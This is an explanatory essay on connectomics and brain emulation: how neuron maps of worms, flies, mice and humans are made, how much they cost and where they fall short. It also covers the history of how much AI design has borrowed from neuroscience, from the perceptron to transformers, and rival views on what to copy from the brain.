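The Blue Brain and Fudan teams had to guess how most of their simulated neurons connected. A connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, replaces those guesses with measurements. Biologists published the first one in 1986, for the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. By September 2026 they had mapped over 166,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. Researchers can use these maps to check how close accurate wiring gets them to a working model of a brain, and to estimate roughly what it would cost to map a human brain.

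### How a connectome is made

Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice in an electron microscope. To make the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, they cut a brain the size of a poppy seed into 7,050 slices and took 21 million pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain*.

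Software then lines up the pictures and traces each neuron through the stack. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes Google's method, in which a neural network starts from one pixel and works outwards to find the other pixels in the same cell. Other programs find the synapses. Finally, human proofreaders rejoin neurons that the software split by mistake and separate those it merged.

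Proofreading takes so long because errors accumulate along a neuron. If the software has a chance p of losing a branch at each slice, it follows the branch through n slices with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An axon one centimetre long can cross 250,000 slices of 40 nanometres. Even if p were one in 100,000, the software would trace only about 8% of such axons correctly from end to end.

Proofreading the female fly's brain took an estimated 33 person-years, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. That is about half an hour per neuron, at 2,000 working hours a year. The male fly's nervous system took 44 person-years, also about half an hour per neuron. Mammalian neurons are larger and have more complicated branches. In a sample of human cortex, expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, according to the LessWrong post *Will whole brain emulation matter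 for the AI transition*. Human labour is therefore the main cost of a large connectome.

Expansion microscopy is an alternative to slicing tissue for the electron microscope. Technicians soak the tissue in a polymer that swells and can enlarge it up to twenty times, so a light microscope can show the fine branches and synapses. They can also stain particular proteins, most of which are invisible in electron microscope images. Zanichelli and colleagues think this method may scale to mammals more cheaply, although nearly all existing maps came from electron microscopes.

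### The record so far

| Year | Tissue | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Whole worm | 302 | about 5,000 | all, traced by hand |
| 2021 | Human cortex, about 1 mm³ | about 16,000 | about 150 million | 104 |
| 2024 | Female fly brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | all |
| 2025 | Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | about 120,000 | 523 million | a small fraction |
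| 2026 | Male fly brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | about 125 million | all |

The worm's wiring diagram took 15 years to complete. The biologists had bought a computer to do the tracing, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory, so they printed the pictures and traced each neuron with coloured pens. The diagram combined sections from several animals. Besides the synapses in the table, it included about 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, which are direct electrical contacts between cells.

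The human sample makes up about 0.00007% of a brain, and people have fully proofread very little of it. The mouse sample, from a project called MICrONS, is more useful because researchers recorded the neurons' activity before mapping them. They imaged the living mouse's brain while showing it short video clips (Princeton University, 2025). One of the project's studies found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect, even across different visual areas.

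Press reports differ on the number of synapses in the male fly. International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million, while Januszewski and Jain give 125 million. The two figures are probably counts of different things. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) reports that software detected 312 million receiving sites. Only 40.1% of these connections, or about 125 million, had both ends on neurons that people had proofread.

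A "complete" connectome therefore contains essentially every neuron but not every connection, because many of the finest twigs are still loose fragments that nobody has attached to a cell. The map is much more reliable for strong connections than for weak ones. If each synapse had an independent 40% chance of being in the map, a ten-synapse connection would be missing only 0.6% of the time, but a single-synapse connection would be missing 60% of the time. In reality, synapses on the same loose twig go missing together, so strong connections may be missing more often than this.

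Comparing the male and female maps suggests that small differences in wiring can matter a great deal. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* reports that just under 5% of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or shaped differently in females. These neurons are concentrated in regions linked to decision making, where they send the same sensory information into different circuits for male and female behaviour. Anyone simplifying a fly's brain would need to identify these neurons and preserve them.

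### Working models of the fly

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, turned the female fly's map into a working model with very little other data. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024), Shiu, Sterne and colleagues gave each of more than 125,000 neurons the same leaky integrate-and-fire equation. They set the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i by a simple rule:

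wᵢⱼ = w₀ × sⱼ × nᵢⱼ

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses in the map, and sⱼ is +1 if neuron j's predicted neurotransmitter excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them. The constant w₀ is the same for the whole brain.

When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire, the signal spread to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This is weak evidence by itself, since they had chosen w₀ to make that motor neuron respond. The neurons in between were a better test. The model predicted which of them would respond to sugar and which could trigger feeding. The researchers checked predictions by using light to switch on the corresponding neurons in real flies, and most held. The model also correctly identified a small circuit that flies use to groom their antennae.

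The model's neurons are silent until someone stimulates them, and it has no body and cannot learn. Sebastian Seung, who co-led the mapping project, therefore went too far when he told The New York Times (2024) that "mind uploading — for a fly, at least — is becoming mainstream science." Feeding and grooming are also favourable cases for the model, because the signals follow fairly short routes through strong connections. Counting synapses may work less well for circuits that sustain their own activity, such as those that track the direction a fly is facing.

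*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) combined the wiring with an assumption about what the circuit is for. The researchers modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. The map supplied the connections but did not show how quickly each type of neuron responds, how active it is at rest, or how strong each type of synapse is, which left 734 unknown numbers.

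To find them, they trained the network to detect motion in clips from a computer-animated film, using standard deep learning methods. They did this 50 times from different starting values. The training used no recordings from flies, but the simulated neurons behaved much like real ones in comparisons with 26 earlier studies. For example, the cells that biologists already knew were sensitive to the direction of motion became sensitive to it in the model.

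This is some of the best evidence that a connectome can help with reverse engineering, and it follows Marr's advice to begin with the problem a system solves. The wiring ruled out most possible circuits, and the task helped select among the rest. But the researchers had to know the task. They could safely assume that this part of the fly detects motion, whereas nobody can state the task of a patch of human prefrontal cortex as precisely. The fly's visual system also repeats a small circuit hundreds of times, which is why 734 numbers were enough to model 45,669 neurons.

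A smaller success comes from a vertebrate, the larval zebrafish. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a model of about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a brainstem circuit that controls the eyes. The model uses simple linear equations, with connections weighted by synapse counts. Although the wiring came from one fish, the model correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position in 20 others. Here too, researchers already knew what the circuit does.

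### Fly wiring and *Doom*

Demonstrations in 2026 used fly wiring to play the video game *Doom*. They are more spectacular than the Berkeley model but much harder to interpret. A fly has no neurons for firing a gun, so the builder must decide which neurons receive the picture and which neurons' activity counts as turning or shooting. If the builder also trains this interface, it may account for most of the system's performance. Engineers have known since the early 2000s that a fixed network with random connections can perform many tasks if they train only the layer that reads its activity, a method called reservoir computing.

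Even an excellent score is therefore no evidence that the fly's wiring helps with the game unless the builders also ran a control with shuffled wiring. In a good control, each neuron would keep its number of inputs and outputs but connect to different partners, and the builders would retrain the interface in the same way. If the shuffled network played just as well, the fly's particular wiring would have contributed nothing.

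### What a map leaves out

An electron microscope shows where synapses are and how large they are, but not how strongly one neuron affects the next. That depends partly on the receptors and ion channels in the cell membranes, which are mostly invisible in the images. Shiu and colleagues used a single constant for all of these effects, and Lappalainen and colleagues had to infer them from a task. Many maps also miss gap junctions.

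Neuromodulators such as dopamine change how neurons respond, so the same wiring can behave differently from one hour to the next. Neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to cells that share no synapse with the releasing neuron. Researchers have sensors for only a few of the hundreds of these chemicals that nervous systems use.

A connectome records a brain's wiring at the moment of death. For anyone hoping to build an AGI, the most important thing it leaves out is the plasticity rule. Two brains with identical wiring could still change differently in response to the same experience. An adult connectome therefore doesn't directly show the brain's starting structure or its way of learning, which are the two things Kurzweil wants.

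A map can still help explain learning when researchers have other evidence about the learning rule. Januszewski and Jain describe a study led by Columbia University that mapped part of the hindbrain of the elephantnose fish, which contains a circuit similar to the cerebellum. The researchers combined the map with other data to model how the circuit learns to predict sensory signals. Januszewski and Jain call this the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. Biologists had already studied plasticity in that circuit for decades, so the map added to what they knew about the learning rule.

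### The worm as a test case

If a wiring diagram were enough to produce a working model, there should be one of the worm C. elegans by now. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for forty years and have since mapped about ten more worms. A laptop can easily simulate the worm's 302 neurons.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the whole animal, from its ion channels to its muscles. Its virtual worm can crawl, but Zanichelli and colleagues say that information in the model passes only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't react to what it touches or smells. Unlike real worms, it does not learn or follow chemical trails.

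BAAIWorm, published in 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, in a closed loop with a body of 96 muscles, and can zigzag towards food. Its builders had electrical recordings from only five representative neurons and had to infer the properties of the others. An optimisation program chose the properties of the synapses so that the activity of the simulated neurons resembled recordings. When the builders removed synapses or gap junctions, the simulated worm moved forward less well, so the connections matter to the model. But the zigzag depended on a large amount of fitting as well as the wiring, and it is only one of the worm's many behaviours.

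The worm is hard to model partly because most of its neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltage rises and falls gradually, so a modeller needs to know how each cell responds across its whole voltage range. Measuring this directly requires cutting open an immobilised worm and recording from one cell or a few at a time. Imaging covers many more neurons but is slow. One of the best datasets, from 16-minute recordings of about 60 freely moving worms, samples roughly 150 neurons in the head less than twice a second.

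The worm's neurons also communicate extensively without synapses. Its genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs. None of the simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides.

*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi et al., 2023) measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. The team engineered worms in which light could activate a single neuron while a microscope recorded the responses of the others. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the anatomy.

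In mutant worms with a defect in the release of neuropeptides, some of the signals disappeared. In many cases one neuron had affected another in less than a second even though no synapse joined them. The measured signals also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomical models did. Neuropeptides therefore carry fast signals as well as slowly adjusting the worm's mood, so a modeller needs to include them from the start.

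This is strong evidence that the worm's map is not enough to explain its activity. The problem may be smaller in other animals, because the worm relies unusually heavily on signals outside synapses and uses fewer spikes. The Berkeley model predicted parts of the fly's behaviour without including any neuropeptides. But biologists have found more than 100 neuropeptides in the zebrafish brain, so a wiring diagram of a vertebrate brain would still leave out plenty of chemical signalling.

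Individual variation is another complication. Zanichelli and colleagues cite studies in which as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections differed between worms of the same age and sex, which is surprising in an animal known for its uniform wiring. Since all these worms can crawl and feed, many of the differences must be unimportant for those behaviours, but a single map doesn't show which ones.

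Critics of brain emulation sometimes unfairly present the worm as forty years of failure. Biologists could not activate chosen neurons in the worm with light until 2005, and could not record from most of its head until later. Many laboratories study the worm, but none has collected all the data a full model needs in a standard form. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed collecting it by activating each neuron and measuring the effects on the others, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments.

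Replacing biological detail with machine learning doesn't avoid the shortage of data. Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict activity for up to about 20 seconds. Their errors shrank with more data, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate from that trend that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

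Zanichelli and colleagues want researchers to collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same small animals and learn rules for how structure determines function. Researchers could then apply those rules to a mammal's connectome. The plan makes sense because they can image fixed tissue for as long as necessary, while recording every neuron in a living mammal may never be practical. Google has released a preliminary dataset that combines activity and wiring from one larval zebrafish. But the plan fails if the rules for small animals don't transfer to mammals, and nobody can test that without sufficiently detailed wiring and activity data from the same mammalian circuit.

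### The cost of a mouse

Wellcome, a British research charity, published the standard cost estimate for a mouse connectome in 2023. According to Asimov Press's summary, imaging would require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years and cost $200 to $300 million, and proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The project could take 17 years in total. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take roughly 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That is nearly three hours for each of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons, close to the rate in the human sample.

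Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adds 800 million dollars for aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer. He says proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, though by his own figures the share is between 86 and 95%. Either way, a mouse connectome won't be affordable until software does most of the proofreading.

Max Schons, who wrote the Asimov Press essay and co-wrote the report with Zanichelli, later claimed that a mouse connectome could cost about 100 million dollars and take five years. His estimate relies on expansion microscopy, a Google tracing system called PATHFINDER, and protein barcodes developed by E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation. Payne, writing for E11 Bio in December 2024, had similarly predicted that costs would fall a hundredfold within five years.

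To barcode neurons, researchers make each one produce a random combination of proteins, which they then stain in different colours. When a branch disappears in one picture and reappears in another, software can match its colours, so a person doesn't have to decide whether it is the same branch. E11's pilot study, in part of a mouse's hippocampus, used 18 proteins. Since each is either present or absent, they allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Giving every neuron in a mouse brain its own code would take at least 27 proteins, though the method can work with fewer if neurons with the same code are far enough apart.

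PATHFINDER would probably not be enough without the barcodes. Schons says it can proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. If this means an hour of human work, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. Wellcome's estimates imply 70,000 to 210,000 dollars per person-year, so the proofreading would cost roughly 260 to 780 million dollars. That is far cheaper, but still well over the entire budget Schons has in mind.

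Payne's forecast assumes that E11 can increase the number of barcodes and the volume of tissue about tenfold each year. It also assumes that light microscopes will produce images for a tenth of the cost of electron microscopes, and that software can process the images quickly enough to avoid storing them all, since storing the raw data could cost more than a billion dollars. E11 is developing this technology and was looking for partners to help scale it up, so the forecast is best read as a target.

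Past progress was much slower. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell by a factor of 165 over roughly four decades, from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. A $100 million mouse would cost about $1.40 per neuron, which would require a further drop by a factor of about 70 in five years. Costs can fall suddenly when a machine takes over a manual step, so the forecast could come true, but only if costs fall much faster than they have so far.

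### From mouse to human

A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse's. If costs rise in proportion, a price of 100 million dollars for a mouse connectome implies about 123 billion dollars for a human one. Scaling Wellcome's figures for proofreading in the same way gives 8.6 to 26 trillion dollars. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a cost of around one dollar per neuron by 2030, which would bring the human total to about 86 billion dollars.

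Counting neurons probably understates the job, because technicians also have to photograph all the tissue between cell bodies. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and those of a human brain 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or 2,000 to 2,800 times as much. If costs rose in proportion to data, the optimistic human figure would be 200 to 280 billion dollars. Finishing in the same five years would take 2,000 to 2,800 times as many microscopes.

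The growth of the maps gives another rough forecast. The largest proofread connectome grew from 302 neurons in 1986 to 166,691 in 2026, doubling about every 4.4 years. A human connectome would take another 19 doublings, which at that pace means around 2109. Growth has been faster since 2020, when the largest map covered 25,000 neurons in half a fly's brain. The size has since doubled about every 2.2 years, a pace that would produce a mouse connectome around 2045 and a human one in the late 2060s. These dates depend on very few data points, but even the faster trend puts a human connectome about four decades later than Kurzweil forecast in 2001.

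This delay matters most for emulation, which needs the whole brain. If the cortex repeats one design, as Kurzweil argues, a much smaller sample might be enough to find it. The MICrONS cubic millimetre already contains about 120,000 cortical neurons, many with recorded activity, but nobody has yet worked out a general cortical algorithm from it.

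## AI built without a blueprint of the brain, 2012 to 2026

In autumn 2012, shortly before Kurzweil's book on the neocortex came out, a neural network called AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest. Given five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, it missed the right one 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. Its builders at the University of Toronto trained a design from the 1980s on 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics processors made for video games, and drew on no new findings about the brain.

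Kurzweil joined Google in December 2012 to work on language. MIT Technology Review (2014) reported that his group was using hierarchical hidden Markov models, while Google, Facebook and others were making major advances in speech recognition with deep learning. Kurzweil said nobody had yet written software that could build complex knowledge from simple parts, but he believed his model would do it. Neural networks got much further with that problem than hidden Markov models. Whether their success counts for or against reverse engineering depends on how much of their design came from the brain.

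### What engineers borrowed

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a switch that turns on when its inputs add up to a threshold. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned by adjusting the weight of each input when it gave a wrong answer. A unit in a modern network still computes much the same thing:

y = φ(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

The xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ are their weights, and b shifts the threshold. The function φ is usually simple, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero.

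Artificial neurons kept the many inputs, adjustable connection strengths and nonlinear response of biological neurons, but left out the timing of spikes, the branching shape of the cell and nearly all of the chemistry. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* quotes the historian Matthew Cobb, who calls the 1943 framework "complete rubbish" as a description of nervous systems. One of his examples is a maggot neuron with 130 inputs and 200 outputs just to signal how far the body has stretched.

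Cobb is right about the biology, but engineers only needed a part from which they could build any function. One unit cannot report whether exactly one of two inputs is on, a limitation that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert made famous in 1969. Two units can:

h = 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, otherwise 0
y = 1 if x₁ + x₂ − 2h ≥ 1, otherwise 0

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil says that this function needs a feedback step, but the circuit above has no feedback, only an extra layer. He recalls Rosenblatt telling him in 1964 that more layers would help the perceptron cope with letters in new sizes and fonts. Rosenblatt hadn't tried this, and it took decades before computers were fast enough for very deep networks to be practical.

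Hubel and Wiesel found two types of cell in the cat's visual cortex. Simple cells respond to an edge at one angle in one place, and complex cells respond to the same edge anywhere in a small area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a neural network with alternating layers modeled on these two types. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar layout to read handwritten digits. AlexNet was a much larger version of LeCun's network.

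Even this borrowing consists of just two ideas, local feature detectors and tolerance for small shifts, repeated over several levels. Engineers also made convolutional networks use the same weights at every position in the picture, which brains don't seem to do. Sliding a 5-by-5 filter over a 28-by-28 image produces 576 units with 14,400 connections, but only 25 different weights. Neurons at opposite ends of the visual cortex have no known way to keep their synapses identical. Layered detectors were also already known in computing. At about the time of the perceptron, Oliver Selfridge proposed a system in which "demons" for the strokes of a letter alert a demon for the whole letter, so engineers might have arrived at something like a convolutional network without the experiments on cats.

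Experience replay borrows more loosely from the brain. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus often fire in the same order as they did along a recent route, but much faster. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, 2015) described a program that learned to play Atari games partly by a similar method. It stored its last million steps of play and trained on random samples from them, so that it didn't train on a run of nearly identical steps. In the game *Breakout* it scored about 317 with replay and 10 without.

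DeepMind's researchers pointed to the hippocampus as an inspiration for experience replay. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known evidence for reactivation in sleeping rats. Rats also replay whole sequences, sometimes backwards, while DeepMind's program picked single steps at random.

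### An algorithm that explained the brain

With temporal-difference learning, the influence ran mostly from computing to neuroscience. Richard Sutton published the general method in 1988 as a way for a program to predict a reward before it arrives. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of the future reward from situation s. When it moves from s to s′ and receives a reward r, it calculates its error,

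δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

and adjusts V(s) by a fraction of δ. The number γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a tone always comes one second before juice worth 1. At first the program predicts nothing, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. After many trials, it predicts the juice as soon as it hears the tone. δ is then close to 0 when the juice arrives and close to 1 at the tone, because nothing predicted the tone. If the juice doesn't arrive, δ is about −1.

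Wolfram Schultz had found the same pattern in the dopamine neurons of monkeys. The neurons fired in a burst at unexpected juice, then, after training, at the signal that predicted it, and they fell silent when expected juice did not come. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) proposed that these neurons broadcast δ. Researchers made sense of the recordings by comparing them with an existing algorithm. Sutton had earlier worked on models of animal conditioning, so his method drew partly on animal behaviour, but not on the brain.

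In 2020, an idea from AI again led to a finding about the brain. AI researchers had improved their programs by making them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Dabney and colleagues, in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for the same thing in mice and found that some dopamine neurons behave as if they expect larger rewards than others do. If AI often leads to findings like this, brain science may gain more from advances in AI than it contributes to them.

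### What follows no known anatomy

The method that trains nearly all modern networks is backpropagation. It works out how much each weight contributed to an error by starting at the output and going backwards. If eⱼ is the share of the error assigned to unit j, a unit i in the layer below gets

eᵢ = φ′(zᵢ) × Σⱼ wⱼᵢeⱼ

where zᵢ is the total input to unit i and wⱼᵢ is the weight of its connection to j. This is the chain rule from calculus, and Quanta Magazine notes that the idea "wasn't directly based in neuroscience". Hinton and colleagues made it widely known in 1986.

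Backpropagation is hard to reconcile with biology because the error has to travel back through the same weights that carried the signal forward. Synapses mostly work in one direction, and a neuron has no obvious way to detect the strengths of the synapses at the far end of its axon. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, raised this objection in 1989. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that fixed, random backward connections work well enough for small problems. Their 2020 paper *Backpropagation and the brain* suggested that the cortex may approximate backpropagation using its feedback connections. Nobody has yet confirmed that it does. If it does, engineers found one of the brain's learning methods without looking for it there.

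The transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the basis of most large language models. It turns each word, or piece of a word, into three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The amount of attention that word t pays to word s is

aₜₛ = exp(qₜ·kₛ / √d) / Σᵤ exp(qₜ·kᵤ / √d)

where d is the length of the lists and the sum covers every word u that t can see. The word then collects the values of the others in proportion to these amounts. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", the word "it" can take information from "trophy". To do this the model keeps the exact keys and values of all the earlier words, and no known structure in the brain does anything similar. The method grew out of machine translation, and one of its attractions was that graphics processors could handle many words at once.

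Shankar and colleagues disagree and claim that attention and large-scale pre-training mirror processes in the cortex and in memory. Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, also sees the fields coming together, as he writes in *Are brains and AI converging?*, an extract from his 2024 book in The Transmitter. Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2022) showed that a modified transformer is mathematically close to an existing model of the hippocampus, and Ev Fedorenko's group has found similarities in how networks and people process sentences. But researchers noticed these resemblances after the networks worked, so the resemblances don't show that anyone borrowed the design from the brain. If very different systems tend to arrive at similar solutions, engineers have less need to study the brain first.

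Large-scale training on text also came from outside neuroscience. The model adjusts its weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

which is its total surprise at each next word, given the words before. Claude Shannon used the same idea around 1950 to measure how predictable English is. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that this loss falls smoothly as the model, the data and the computing power grow. Laboratories could therefore estimate how much improvement in prediction they would get for their money. No theory of the cortex has offered anything as useful to an investor.

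### Aeroplanes and birds

Kurzweil likes to compare reverse engineering the brain with the invention of flight. He says that engineers took one subtle principle, Bernoulli's, and built the whole of aviation by concentrating and amplifying it. For a steady flow of air at one height, the principle is

p + ½ρv² = constant

where p is the pressure, ρ the density and v the speed. Air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath, so the pressure above is lower and the wing rises. In the same way, Kurzweil thinks, engineers can take the cortex's principle and run it on a scale that biology never reached.

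The history doesn't fit this very well. Daniel Bernoulli published the principle in 1738 in a book on fluids, and he did not get it from birds. His equation also doesn't explain why the air moves faster over the top of a wing. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out a mathematical theory of that between 1902 and 1906, and the Wright brothers made their first powered flight in 1903 without it. The brothers had measurements from a home-made wind tunnel, where they tested up to 200 small wings in 1901.

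Critics of brain-first AI say that people built aircraft without first explaining how feathers work. Marr made a related point when he compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. He thought one had to understand aerodynamics before the shape of a feather would make sense.

Birds did help the Wright brothers, though. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved, birdlike wings, and the Wrights started from his tables. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards balance by twisting their wingtips, and the brothers controlled their first aircraft by twisting its wings. Orville later compared learning flight from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because an observer sees how it works only after knowing what to look for. Neuroscientists had much the same experience with dopamine.

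The comparison with flight therefore supports borrowing hints from the brain more than extracting a blueprint. It is weaker for both sides, though, because progress toward general intelligence is harder to measure. Anyone could see whether an aircraft flew, and the Wrights could use a wind tunnel to find out within minutes whether one wing was better than another. AI researchers also have quick measurements, such as the loss on new text, but they don't agree on how closely these track general intelligence.

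### Kurzweil's later position

By 2024, Kurzweil was using aviation to make a different point. He compared early neural networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, a good idea that had to wait for lighter and stronger materials. In his account, the networks lacked cheap computing, and the computing power a dollar could buy grew about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016. His explanation involves no discovery about the brain, and is close to Kokotajlo's argument that the inventors of the aeroplane were mainly waiting for an engine.

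In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil expected the algorithms to come from reverse engineering. He now writes that deep learning is already "re-creating the powers of the neocortex", with networks modelled at least roughly on mammalian brains. He also expects superhuman AI to come before the most ambitious brain technology, and to help engineers connect the neocortex to computers. According to Losey (2024), in *Ray Kurzweil's New Book*, his new book names three remaining gaps on the way to AGI, all in AI's abilities rather than in neuroscience: contextual memory, common sense and social interaction.

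The hardware half of Kurzweil's original forecast has held up. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his date for human-level AI depended on both hardware and software. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, roughly a doubling every 16 months. The brain models he expected to supply the software have not arrived, and different software has used the additional computing.

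Kurzweil could argue that engineers found the cortex's method by trial and error, so the networks confirm his theory. He would need evidence that the networks and the cortex work the same way. If any successful network counts as a re-creation of the neocortex, no result in AI could count against his theory.

### Rival views of what to copy

Sutton thinks engineers should copy very little of the brain. In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that methods that make good use of growing computing power, mainly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He predicts systems with a lot of built-in structure will do well at first and then fall behind.

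In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton called large language models a dead end because they imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, though people often treat him as an advocate of these models. His essay is a strong argument against programming in the contents of a mind, but a weaker one against copying the brain's way of learning, because that would itself be a general method.

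Anthony Zador thinks that AI lacks the innate structure that evolution gives to animals. In Nautilus' *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), he describes a project in which his student Nikhil Bhattasali gave an AI system part of a worm's wiring, about two dozen neurons. The system learned to swim much faster with the wiring than without it. *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), by Zador and 26 colleagues including LeCun and Hawkins, proposes an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to deal with the physical world as skilfully as the real one.

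If they are right, physical skills will remain harder than conversation for machines without such structure. Progress in robotics partly challenges this prediction. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could do cleaning tasks in kitchens and bedrooms it had never seen, after general training on pictures, text and robot data. The model still made many mistakes and was clearly less capable than a competent housekeeper.

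Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, go further than Zador. They argue that no amount of scaling can give language models grounded understanding, causal reasoning or lasting memory, and that AGI will need separate modules for memory and reasoning, partly inspired by the brain. They attribute these limits to the models' architecture, but they infer them from what models could not do as of early 2025. Newer models with similar architectures may overcome some of them.

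Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, accepts that today's language models are missing something but thinks it could be small. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain's volume, learns nearly everything from scratch. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has innate circuits that provide drives and rewards. An engineer would need the first system's learning algorithm and some version of the second system, but could ignore everything an adult brain has learned.

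The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone takes a similar view, with more emphasis on the rewards. In 2016 he argued with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording that the brain trains different areas on different goals at different ages. The puzzle is how genes can attach a reward or a fear to something that a person has to learn about. Genes cannot contain an adult's concept of a spider, but an innate circuit could react to small, dark, scuttling shapes while part of the learning system learns to predict that reaction. Once the person has learned what spiders are, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" also triggers the prediction, so the crude innate circuit can influence thoughts that it could not detect itself.

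Some evidence supports the division. *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain* (Siletti et al., 2023) reports an especially large variety of neurons in the midbrain and hindbrain, as one would expect if evolution put many specific instructions there and relied more on learning in the cortex. The finding also suggests that the reward system may be the harder half to understand. Byrnes thinks this matters more for making AGI safe than for building it, because he believes human social instincts come from that system. He expects language models to stall before AGI and a new algorithm, which may need only modest computing power, to overtake them quite suddenly.

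In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, including Zador and Marblestone, recommend copying selected features of the brain. They propose, among other things, working out the brain's loss functions, the quantities that its learning acts to reduce, which they consider a project at Marr's top level. They expect detailed simulation to take many years and waste a great deal of computing power, but they also warn that focusing only on the higher levels might miss details that matter.

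Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long promoted whole brain emulation, draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody knows which high-level features produce intelligence, he argues, the safest course is to copy the low-level structure, which should reproduce those features too. He proposes dividing the brain into pieces small enough for researchers to measure how each one turns inputs into outputs, fitting a model to each piece, and connecting the models. This approach implies that a working copy will come before a theory of intelligence. The position is consistent, but it depends on measurements that nobody can yet make even for all 302 neurons of a worm.

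In the newest proposal, *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) suggests training large AI models directly on recordings of human brain activity, rather than copying the brain's structure or rules. Donoso hopes that brain scans contain useful information about how people reach their answers that never appears in actions other people can observe, such as text and speech.

He proposes two methods. The first, "reinforcement learning from human brain", would use brain signals to adjust models, much as companies already use people's ratings of their answers. The second, "chain of thought from human brain", would use brain signals to guide the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Because brain recordings are scarce and expensive, he would save them for the steps where they help most and continue to use ordinary data for everything else. He predicts improvements in perception,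 values, planning and the use of concepts, and calls the approach a middle ground between scaling and new brain-inspired designs.

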